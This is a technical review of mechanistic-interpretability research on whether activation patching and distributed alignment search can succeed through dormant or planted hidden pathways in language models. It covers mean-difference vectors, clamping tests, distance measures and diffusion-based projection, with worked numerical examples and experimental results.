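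Other evidence supports the direction in the residual stream. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' choice between the names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that signal the position of the repeated name also contribute to this direction. The location helps too, because everything that earlier layers compute at this word passes through the residual stream and none of it can bypass the patch, whereas some of it can bypass a patch to an MLP alone.

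Memorizing the training prompts does not explain the result for the MLP, because the team tested the directions with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights have not learned to represent the order of names, so a successful patch is poor evidence that an MLP represents it.

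The team found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL give wrong answers to factual prompts, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why one model-editing method can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed the method, which alters an MLP's output weights, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that it works in these layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway.

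### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They agree that MLPs will commonly contain directions of this kind, because a network's activity can vary in directions that later layers don't use. But they regard this as a fact about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion". They also consider the evidence from real language models weak.

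One objection from Wu and colleagues is that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that the third unit, with the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of this direction can affect the output. They calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

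This calculation depends on leaving the shorter direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch changes the output by

((*x*′ − *x*)/√5) × √5 = *x*′ − *x*,

which is the whole effect. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but this calculation gives the opposite result.) However, the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling. The network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so removing the irrelevant part leaves the same direction in both cases. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the correct one. The test therefore fails in the three-unit network whichever way one does it. This says little about GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions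 and the useful parts of two directions can differ.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their small network is artificial, since choosing different axes for the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that such a change of axes is less plausible in a language model, where the new axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The direction in GPT-2's MLP made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of cases. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a 50% reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. If only two names are possible and a patch lowers the right one's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference is halved but the model still gives the right name.

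The reduction of 46.7% was not trivial, because the odds for the right name started at about 33 to 1 and ended at about 6 or 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts usually contribute to a signal, and that three parts with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. Still, a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would not have concluded that this MLP mattered. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also got about 4% for the MLP, compared with 70% for the residual stream.

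Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model give one answer, and many directions may do that. In DAS, a direction is supposed to be trained on many examples and tested on others.

Neither experiment clearly shows DAS finding a misleading direction with high accuracy when used as its developers recommend. The experiment on names used separate test prompts but had low accuracy, while the factual experiment often changed the answer but had no separate test facts. Liu and Chen later planted hidden pathways in language models and found that DAS could succeed mostly through them. However, successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed almost no sign of relying on such pathways.

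Much of the disagreement over the word "illusion" is about what a patch is supposed to show. The learned direction in the MLP can shift GPT-2's answer, and Wu and colleagues are right that this is a discovery about the network. But it would be wrong to infer that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names. Both groups conclude that it carries hardly any of this information.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

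Patching the learned direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts and the changes are small, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

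In the two-unit example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1 and patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 1, so patching both has no effect. Makelov and colleagues note that one can also describe their result as two directions whose effects normally cancel.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects and so favours directions with larger effects than the network itself produces. In one example, a small language model completed a movie review, and the researchers patched the last state before the output. Replacing the whole state had exactly the same effect as changing the input, but patching the direction that DAS learned had three times that effect. In fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect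 of changing the input.

At most locations inside the networks, DAS with its usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state, including at some locations where patching the whole state had no significant effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score for DAS was two to three times the score for patching the whole state. A higher score may therefore reflect the training objective rather than a cleaner isolation of a concept.

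The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (141% compared with 124%), so a larger effect alone does not show that a direction depends on a dormant pathway.

### How far interventions move a state

A dormant direction has the same value on all natural inputs, so a patch that activates it produces an off-distribution state. Harmless patches can also produce off-distribution states. In the three-unit network, natural states have the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Patching only the third unit gives (*x*, 0, *x*′), which no input produces, but the patch is harmless because the first unit has no effect on the output.

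Grant and colleagues showed that patching almost unavoidably produces states outside the natural set. Suppose it never did. Take any combination of values that the units reach separately in natural states. A researcher could start from one natural state and patch in these values one unit at a time, and each step would give another natural state. The natural set would therefore contain every such combination. If the set is also convex, with no holes or dents, it must be a box aligned with the axes. Patching can therefore lead outside a convex set of any other shape, such as the disc in the first section. The same argument applies to DAS, which patches values along learned axes instead of individual units.

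The team then measured how far three common interventions move the states of real models:

- They added mean-difference vectors to the activations of Llama 3 8B.
- They replaced activations in the same model with the reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.
- They patched Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, using Boundless DAS. This version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

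Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was larger between the intervened and natural states than between two sets of natural states, even with methods that were very accurate at producing the intended behaviour. The distance doesn't show whether the divergence affects the claim being tested, so they do not conclude that the methods or the findings based on them are wrong.

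### Harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues consider changes in the behavioural null-space harmless to many claims. For a computation ψ and a set of states *X*, they define it as

*N*(ψ, *X*) = {**v** : ψ(**x** + **v**) = ψ(**x**) for every **x** in *X*}.

A change belongs to it only if applying the change anywhere in *X* leaves the result the same. ψ might be a single layer or everything from one layer to the output.

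Suppose two variables in a network normally rise and fall together, taking the values (1, 1) or (3, 3), and later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching the second variable's value from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which no natural input produces. The output stays the same because the sign has not changed. The patch is harmless if the claim is that only the sign of the second variable affects the output. It could be misleading if the claim is about how the layers in between process the variable's size, because the patch may change their activity in an unnatural way.

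A researcher may also want to make a change in the null-space to check that it has no effect. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless changes can be right for every claim.

Changes outside the null-space can produce convincing but misleading results. In one of the team's examples, a network decides by the sign of

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄.

On natural inputs, *h*₁ always equals *h*₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends only on *h*₃ and *h*₄. Two natural states are (1, 1, 1, 1), with *y* = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), with *y* = −1. Patching only *h*₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes *y* to −1, which wrongly suggests that *h*₂ determines the decision on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

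### The four-input example

Their main example is a network that flips its answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate. It has four inputs, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and three units:

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Class A has (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with a mean of (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the mean-difference vector,

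**δ** = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding **δ** to a class-B state is supposed to turn it into class A. For the first class-B state, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the units become

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5) = ReLU(−0.25) = 0

*u*₂ = ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0

*u*₃ = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

| State | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
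| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus **δ**: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus **δ**: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first class-B state, the answer flips to A as predicted, but the whole score comes from *u*₃, which is inactive in every natural state. The patch activates *u*₃ by making *h*₄ negative, although *h*₄ is always 0 or 1 in natural states. The second class-B state also flips, but through *u*₁, which one of the natural class-A states uses too. A researcher who only counted correct answers would report complete success and miss that the same vector works through a normally inactive pathway in one case and an ordinary unit in the other.

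Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a patch by moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of the natural class-A states. In this example, the hull is the line segment between the two class-A states. The nearest point to the first patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that the effect depended on the unnatural state.

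But that point is the mean of class A, and the network does not classify it as A. Moving the second patched state gives the same point, so its flip also disappears, even though that flip did not use *u*₃. The check cannot distinguish the two cases in this network. An average of natural states may be unnatural, so returning a patched state to the convex hull can remove an effect for reasons unrelated to a hidden pathway.

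### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway may also have no visible consequence in the experiment but change the answer elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they extend the network with a context value, *c*, and three outputs:

*y*_A = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.5*u*₃

*y*_B = 0.25

*y*_C = *u*₃ + *c* − 1

The largest output determines the class, and A wins a tie with B. For the first patched state, *u*₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so *y*_A and *y*_B are both 0.25 and *y*_C is *c* − 0.5. When *c* is 0, the class is A, as intended, but only because of the tie rule. The class changes to C when *c* is above 0.75, because *y*_C is then greater than 0.25.

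In natural states *u*₃ is 0, so *y*_C is *c* − 1. For both class-B states and the first class-A state, the largest competing output is 0.25, so the network switches to C only when *c* is above 1.25. For the other class-A state, *y*_A is 0.5, so *c* must be above 1.5. Grant and colleagues say that *c* would not naturally produce class C below 1. That is true, but their equations put the lowest natural threshold at 1.25. So when *c* is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch gives an answer that no natural state would give. This range is twice as wide as the one they describe.

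An experiment with *c* fixed at 0 would miss this. A language model has too many possible contexts to test them all, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting any divergence outside the null-space.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second objective to DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, the researcher finds natural states that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce. If **h**\* is the average of these states and **ĥ** is the patched state, DAS then minimizes

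*L* = *L*_DAS + ε[½‖**ĥ** − **h**\*‖² − ½cos(**ĥ**, **h**\*)].

*L*_DAS is the usual penalty for wrong outputs. The term in brackets is smaller when the patched state is close to **h**\* and points in a similar direction, and ε sets the weight of this term.

The team added this loss to the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. With small values of ε, the patched states moved closer to natural ones while interchange accuracy stayed about the same, so ordinary DAS had introduced more divergence than that accuracy required. The dataset contained few natural states with the required values, so the team had to generate a suitable text for each patch.

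A modified version of the loss applies only to the dimensions that distributed alignment search (DAS) has assigned to a variable, and it can train the alignment without the usual penalty for wrong outputs. In a test on simulated activations with ten classes, two relevant dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007. Interchange accuracy was 99.7% with ordinary DAS and 99.9% with the new loss.

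The new loss also helped when the team learned the directions from one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the distance. Distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs also differed in their training objectives, so this correlation does not prove that divergence caused the lower accuracy.

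The loss penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a patched state can activate a hidden pathway even when it is very close to a natural one. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both limits and have tested the modified version only in simple simulations. The target can also be wrong. In the four-input example, the network does not classify the average of the natural class-A states as A. Training patches to reach that average would reduce the divergence but make the patches fail, unless the penalty for wrong outputs prevented this.

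### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally searches only linear maps, which rotate or stretch the activation space. This assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions, but some variables may have curved representations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers allow any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables.

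They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that every output has some hidden state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a look-up table. It can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and choose a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes.

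Experiments with trainable maps gave similar results. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task with language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Researchers using linear maps had previously found that in a simpler network trained to compare objects, the first layer was easier to align than later ones. This difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

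Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this universal fit, but a linear map can miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't rule out dormant pathways, since the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found were linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the Pythia models trained, so the map's complexity may provide information about the network that accuracy alone does not.

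## Tests for telling sound interventions from misleading ones

A patch that changes a model's answer as predicted may have worked through the model's ordinary mechanism or through a hidden pathway. In a real language model nobody knows which, so researchers normally can't check whether a test for misleading patches gives the right results. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to identify the harmful off-distribution states.

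Liu and Chen solved the problem of checking interventions in September 2026 by adding hidden pathways to real models. They can switch these pathways off and repeat an intervention to see whether its success depended on the pathways.

### Planted pathways

The experiments used four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the subject's gender or number.

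A planted unit works much like *h* in the two-input network from the first section. If **x** is the input to one of the model's MLPs and **u** is a chosen direction, the unit computes

*a* = ReLU(**u**·**x** − *b*).

The threshold *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of **u**·**x** on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. The unit becomes active only if an intervention pushes the activations further along **u** than any of these prompts does.

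Each altered model has 24 such units. Half of them use directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half use directions along which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. The pathways belong to one of four families, which differ in how the planted units affect the answer:

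- **Silent** pathways write directly to the model's output.
- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing MLP unit that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing units.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 existing units and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions. Some copied a whole activation from the other prompt in the pair, and some added a mean-difference vector at up to five times its usual length. The rest used versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction to patch. One version could not use the direction DAS had found in the unaltered model or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. If the ordinary signal lies entirely in these excluded directions, any success must come from something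 other than that signal.

An intervention succeeds if the model switches to the other prompt's answer. Liu and Chen call this a wrong-mechanism success if turning the pathways off switches the answer back. Suppose the new answer leads by 3 logits with the pathways on. If it trails by 1 with them off, the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success. If it still leads by 0.5, the success counts as sound, even though the pathways supplied five sixths of the lead.

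### Distance from natural states

An obvious test is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen evaluated this and other tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, the test tends to give sound successes the higher scores. For example, if two misleading patches score 3 and 5 and three sound ones score 1, 2 and 4, the misleading patch scores higher in five of the six pairs of one misleading and one sound patch, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

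One measure was the distance to the nearest natural state. Another, local PCA, fitted a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural states and measured the distance to that surface. On the gender task, both performed worse than chance for every model and pathway family, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. On the verb task, both performed worse than chance in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and close to chance in the two Pythia models.

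A misleading patch can be closer to natural states than a sound one. Suppose a researcher adds a mean-difference vector at random strengths from 0 to 5. The ordinary mechanism changes the answer at strengths above 3, but a planted pathway changes it at strengths above 1. Successes between 1 and 3 depend on the planted pathway, while those above 3 would have happened without it. If distance from natural states grows with strength, every misleading success is closer than every sound one, so a test that treats greater distance as a sign of a misleading patch has an AUROC of 0.

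Liu and Chen suggest a similar explanation, that the pathways let small, typical-looking changes flip the decision, while genuine successes often need larger changes. Their label also contributes, because it counts a strong intervention as sound whenever the ordinary mechanism would have been enough. They also tried a label that covers any intervention, successful or not, that gets more than half of its lead from the pathways. With that label, the two distances reached 0.53 to 0.80 on the gender task. A large distance is therefore some evidence that a pathway was active, but a small one is no reason to trust a successful patch.

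More elaborate measures gave inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance along each direction by how much natural activations vary in that direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 depending on the model, task and family. Grant and colleagues had proposed isolating the unnatural part of a patched state, adding it to other natural states and measuring how much the output changes. That method scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

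### Clamping later units to their natural range

The test that Liu and Chen propose looks at what the patch does further on in the model:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP unit separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer the model gives and by how much it leads.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later unit to its natural range for that answer. A unit above its range gets the highest value in the range, and a unit below it gets the lowest.
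4. Measure how much of the lead disappears.

They divide the lost lead by a typical natural lead:

score = (lead before clamping − lead after clamping)/(median natural lead).

If natural prompts typically give a lead of 4, and clamping reduces a patched run's lead from 5 to 1, the score is 1. A negative score counts as zero.

Clamping can distinguish the two changes of class in the previous section's four-input example, which moving the patched state cannot do. Clamping returns the normally silent unit *u*₃ to 0, so the change that depended on it disappears. The other change came through *u*₁, whose value of 0.25 also occurs in a natural class-A state, so clamping doesn't alter *u*₁ and the change remains.

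The clamping test also ignores changes that later units don't respond to. Liu and Chen compared it with distance measures on a small artificial classifier, setting each test's threshold to catch 90% of the misleading interventions. The distance measures then flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless null-space changes, and the clamping test flagged none.

In the language models, the clamping test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. High scores are expected here, because all three families push individual units outside their natural range, which is what the test detects. For silent pathways the natural range is zero, so clamping is almost the same as switching the pathways off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the label. They describe all three families as a sanity check.

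Two comparisons help explain why the test works. Measuring how unusual the later activations were, without clamping anything, gave AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.94 for the same families. Unusual activity may not influence the answer, and clamping measures whether it does. Clamping only the units that are almost never active in natural runs gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.77 for hijack and distributed pathways, because those pathways use units that are often active in natural runs too.

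### Unnatural combinations of ordinary values

The in-range family is the informative one because it shows that clamping each unit to its natural range can miss an unnatural combination of values. Suppose ten units each add between 0 and 1 to the score for "she". On natural prompts, no more than three of them are above 0 at once, so they add at most 3. An intervention that raises all ten to 1 adds 10. Every unit is still within its natural range, so clamping changes nothing and the test doesn't detect that the total is above its natural maximum.

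Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's activations towards a natural combination before clamping them. They fitted a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural activations from runs with the same answer, and projected the activations onto it. The AUROCs for in-range pathways were:

| Model | Task | Clamping only | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
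| GPT-2 small | Verb | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helped a great deal in the Pythia models and on one of the two tasks in Qwen2.5-7B. On the other, the gender task, no test was reliably better than chance, although few of the altered models had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. A researcher with a new model and task would not know in advance which row of the table applied.

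### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

Training a patch makes a hidden pathway more likely to matter. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the pathways supplied most of the lead in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On the verb task, that share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 small to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen think DAS largely ignored the pathways in GPT-2 small because that model has a strong natural signal for the verb.

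In GPT-2 small, they also trained DAS with a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task, this cut the share of successes that came mostly through the three easily visible kinds of pathway from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a direction that worked through the ordinary mechanism had already been available. With the penalty, the restricted version of DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still came mostly through those pathways.

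These percentages show that a patch can have a high success rate while hardly using the ordinary mechanism. They do not estimate how often DAS goes wrong in practice, because the pathways were planted.

### Results in unmodified models

To look for natural hidden pathways, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the same models without planted units. They counted the successful interventions with a score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

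In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen tested a restricted form of DAS that could not use the ordinary DAS direction or the direction along which activations vary most. It still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. The model's genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. If so, success with a restricted direction is not by itself evidence of a hidden pathway.

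In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1 under the same restriction. When the researchers excluded the top four directions, 47 of 155 did. On the gender task, the share was 12% to 14%. All of these cases came from patching the last word of the prompt at one layer, and they involved naturally active units that the patch had pushed outside their natural range. Restricted DAS succeeded in only about 6% of attempts on the verb task, so the suspicious cases were about 2% of all attempts. Standard patches at the same place produced almost no such cases.

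Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Clamping might also exaggerate how much the answer depended on the unusual activity, since later layers can react to the clamping itself, as they do to ablation.

An intervention can also score above 1 when the answer would have been the same without the unusual activity. In a small additional experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and planted hijack pathways, 283 of 447 successes scored above 1, but only 116 of the 447 were wrong-mechanism successes. So at least 167 of the high scores came from interventions that would have succeeded anyway. The same could be true of many of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B.

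### What the positive control can detect

A low count could mean that hidden pathways are rare or that the test cannot find them. To find out which, Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to the models with planted pathways. The cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

For the first three families, the control makes the low count meaningful. If natural pathways of this sort were as easy to catch as the planted ones, a count of 0.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 1% at most. For in-range pathways, the count is almost no evidence of the true rate, because the test might flag only 2.6% of successes or fewer even if every success in an unmodified model depended on an unnatural combination of ordinary values. In GPT-2 small on the gender task, the test flagged none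 of the 71 planted cases.

The test covers only MLP units at the last word of the prompt, and in the two largest models it skips every other layer. Neither the test nor its control can detect pathways that run through attention heads, other words or the skipped layers. The test also takes its natural ranges from the same templates that the interventions use, so a unit that looks out of range on sentences about kings and queens may reach the same value in ordinary prose. Whether the test should flag that unit depends on whether the claim is about the template or about the model's use in general.

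All of this evidence comes from a single preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. The authors ran the three larger models with three random seeds each, and the main conclusions held every time. But when they repeated one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of the clamping test fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute the differences to small numerical variations that affect how DAS trains. Averages over many experiments are more stable, but a researcher who ran the test once on one model could easily get an unrepresentative result.

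### Distance flags in a software library

Researchers already have access to simpler safeguards. *reward-lens*, the library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, checks each patched activation by its Mahalanobis distance from natural ones. It flags the patch if the distance is greater than 2. It then calls a flagged patch harmless if it changed less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers' scores, and pernicious otherwise. Finally, it calculates

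reliability = 1 − (number of pernicious patches)/(number of parts patched),

and warns the user if this is below 0.7. In a model with 64 parts, the warning appears once 20 of them have pernicious patches.

There are two problems with this procedure. The first is the cutoff. If **a** is an activation with *d* dimensions, and **μ** and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations, the squared distance is

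*D*² = (**a** − **μ**)ᵀΣ⁻¹(**a** − **μ**).

The squared distance averages exactly *d*, the number of dimensions, over natural activations. The models in the library's paper have 4,096 dimensions, so ordinary activations would have distances of about √4,096, or 64, and a cutoff of 2 would flag almost all of them. The paper describes the cutoff as a number of standard deviations, so the software may rescale the distance, but the published formula doesn't.

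A better cutoff would not solve the second problem, which is that a sound patch of an important part also produces a large effect. The rule would label such a patch pernicious whenever it was flagged as distant. It would also pass misleading patches that stay close to natural states, as many did in Liu and Chen's experiments. The paper does not test the flags and describes them as only a partial mitigation.

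### Projection onto a learned model of activations

A researcher can also try to repair an unnatural state instead of flagging it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations that Llama language models produced while reading web text. Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from examples. To repair a steered activation, the team mixed it with an equal proportion of noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps.

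Suppose an activation is a single number that is naturally always −1 or 1, and steering has pushed it to 3. Mixing it half and half with noise gives around 1.5. A natural 1 mixed the same way would give around 0.5, and a natural −1 around −0.5, so the noisy value is much more likely to have come from 1. The diffusion model therefore returns 1, which keeps the direction of the steering but removes the excess. Adding more noise makes the correction stronger but preserves less of the original activation.

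The repair improved steering. The team often had to add vectors at least as long as the activation itself, which tends to make the text repetitive or incoherent. With the diffusion model, the text expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, as graded by another language model. This held for sparse autoencoder features and for vectors that gave a model a particular persona.

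However, Luo and colleagues tested whether the text was fluent and on topic, not whether the model produced it through its ordinary mechanism. The projection also introduces errors. A perfect projection would leave natural activations unchanged, but this one altered them enough to make the language model's predictions slightly worse, about a quarter as much as a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions did. Activations that the diffusion model generated from pure noise looked almost the same as real ones in a two-dimensional plot, but by a more sensitive measure of distance between distributions, they were more than twice as far from real activations as two samples of real activations were from each other.

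The diffusion model also processes the activation at each word without using the rest of the text. In the first section's example, the activations copied from "king" into a sentence about a queen are natural on their own, so the projection should change them little. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several words together. They also suggest using the diffusion model to flag unusual activations, but Liu and Chen's results give reason to doubt that any measure of the patched state alone will identify the misleading successes.

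### Held-out contexts

Researchers can test an intervention in contexts that weren't used to find it, without needing a model of natural activations. This can expose the dormant changes described in the previous section. Grant and colleagues think that large enough sets of test interventions can meet the needs of many practical projects.

Testing a patch in more contexts makes it easier to detect a rare problem. If the patch goes wrong in a share *q* of contexts, the chance of missing the problem in *n* randomly chosen contexts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a problem that appears in 1% of contexts, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. Tests built from one template are not a random sample of contexts, so even a large number of them could miss the problem.

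Tests on held-out contexts also measure only changes in the output, so a patch that gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism in every context would pass them all. For example, the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs kept its effect on new prompts.
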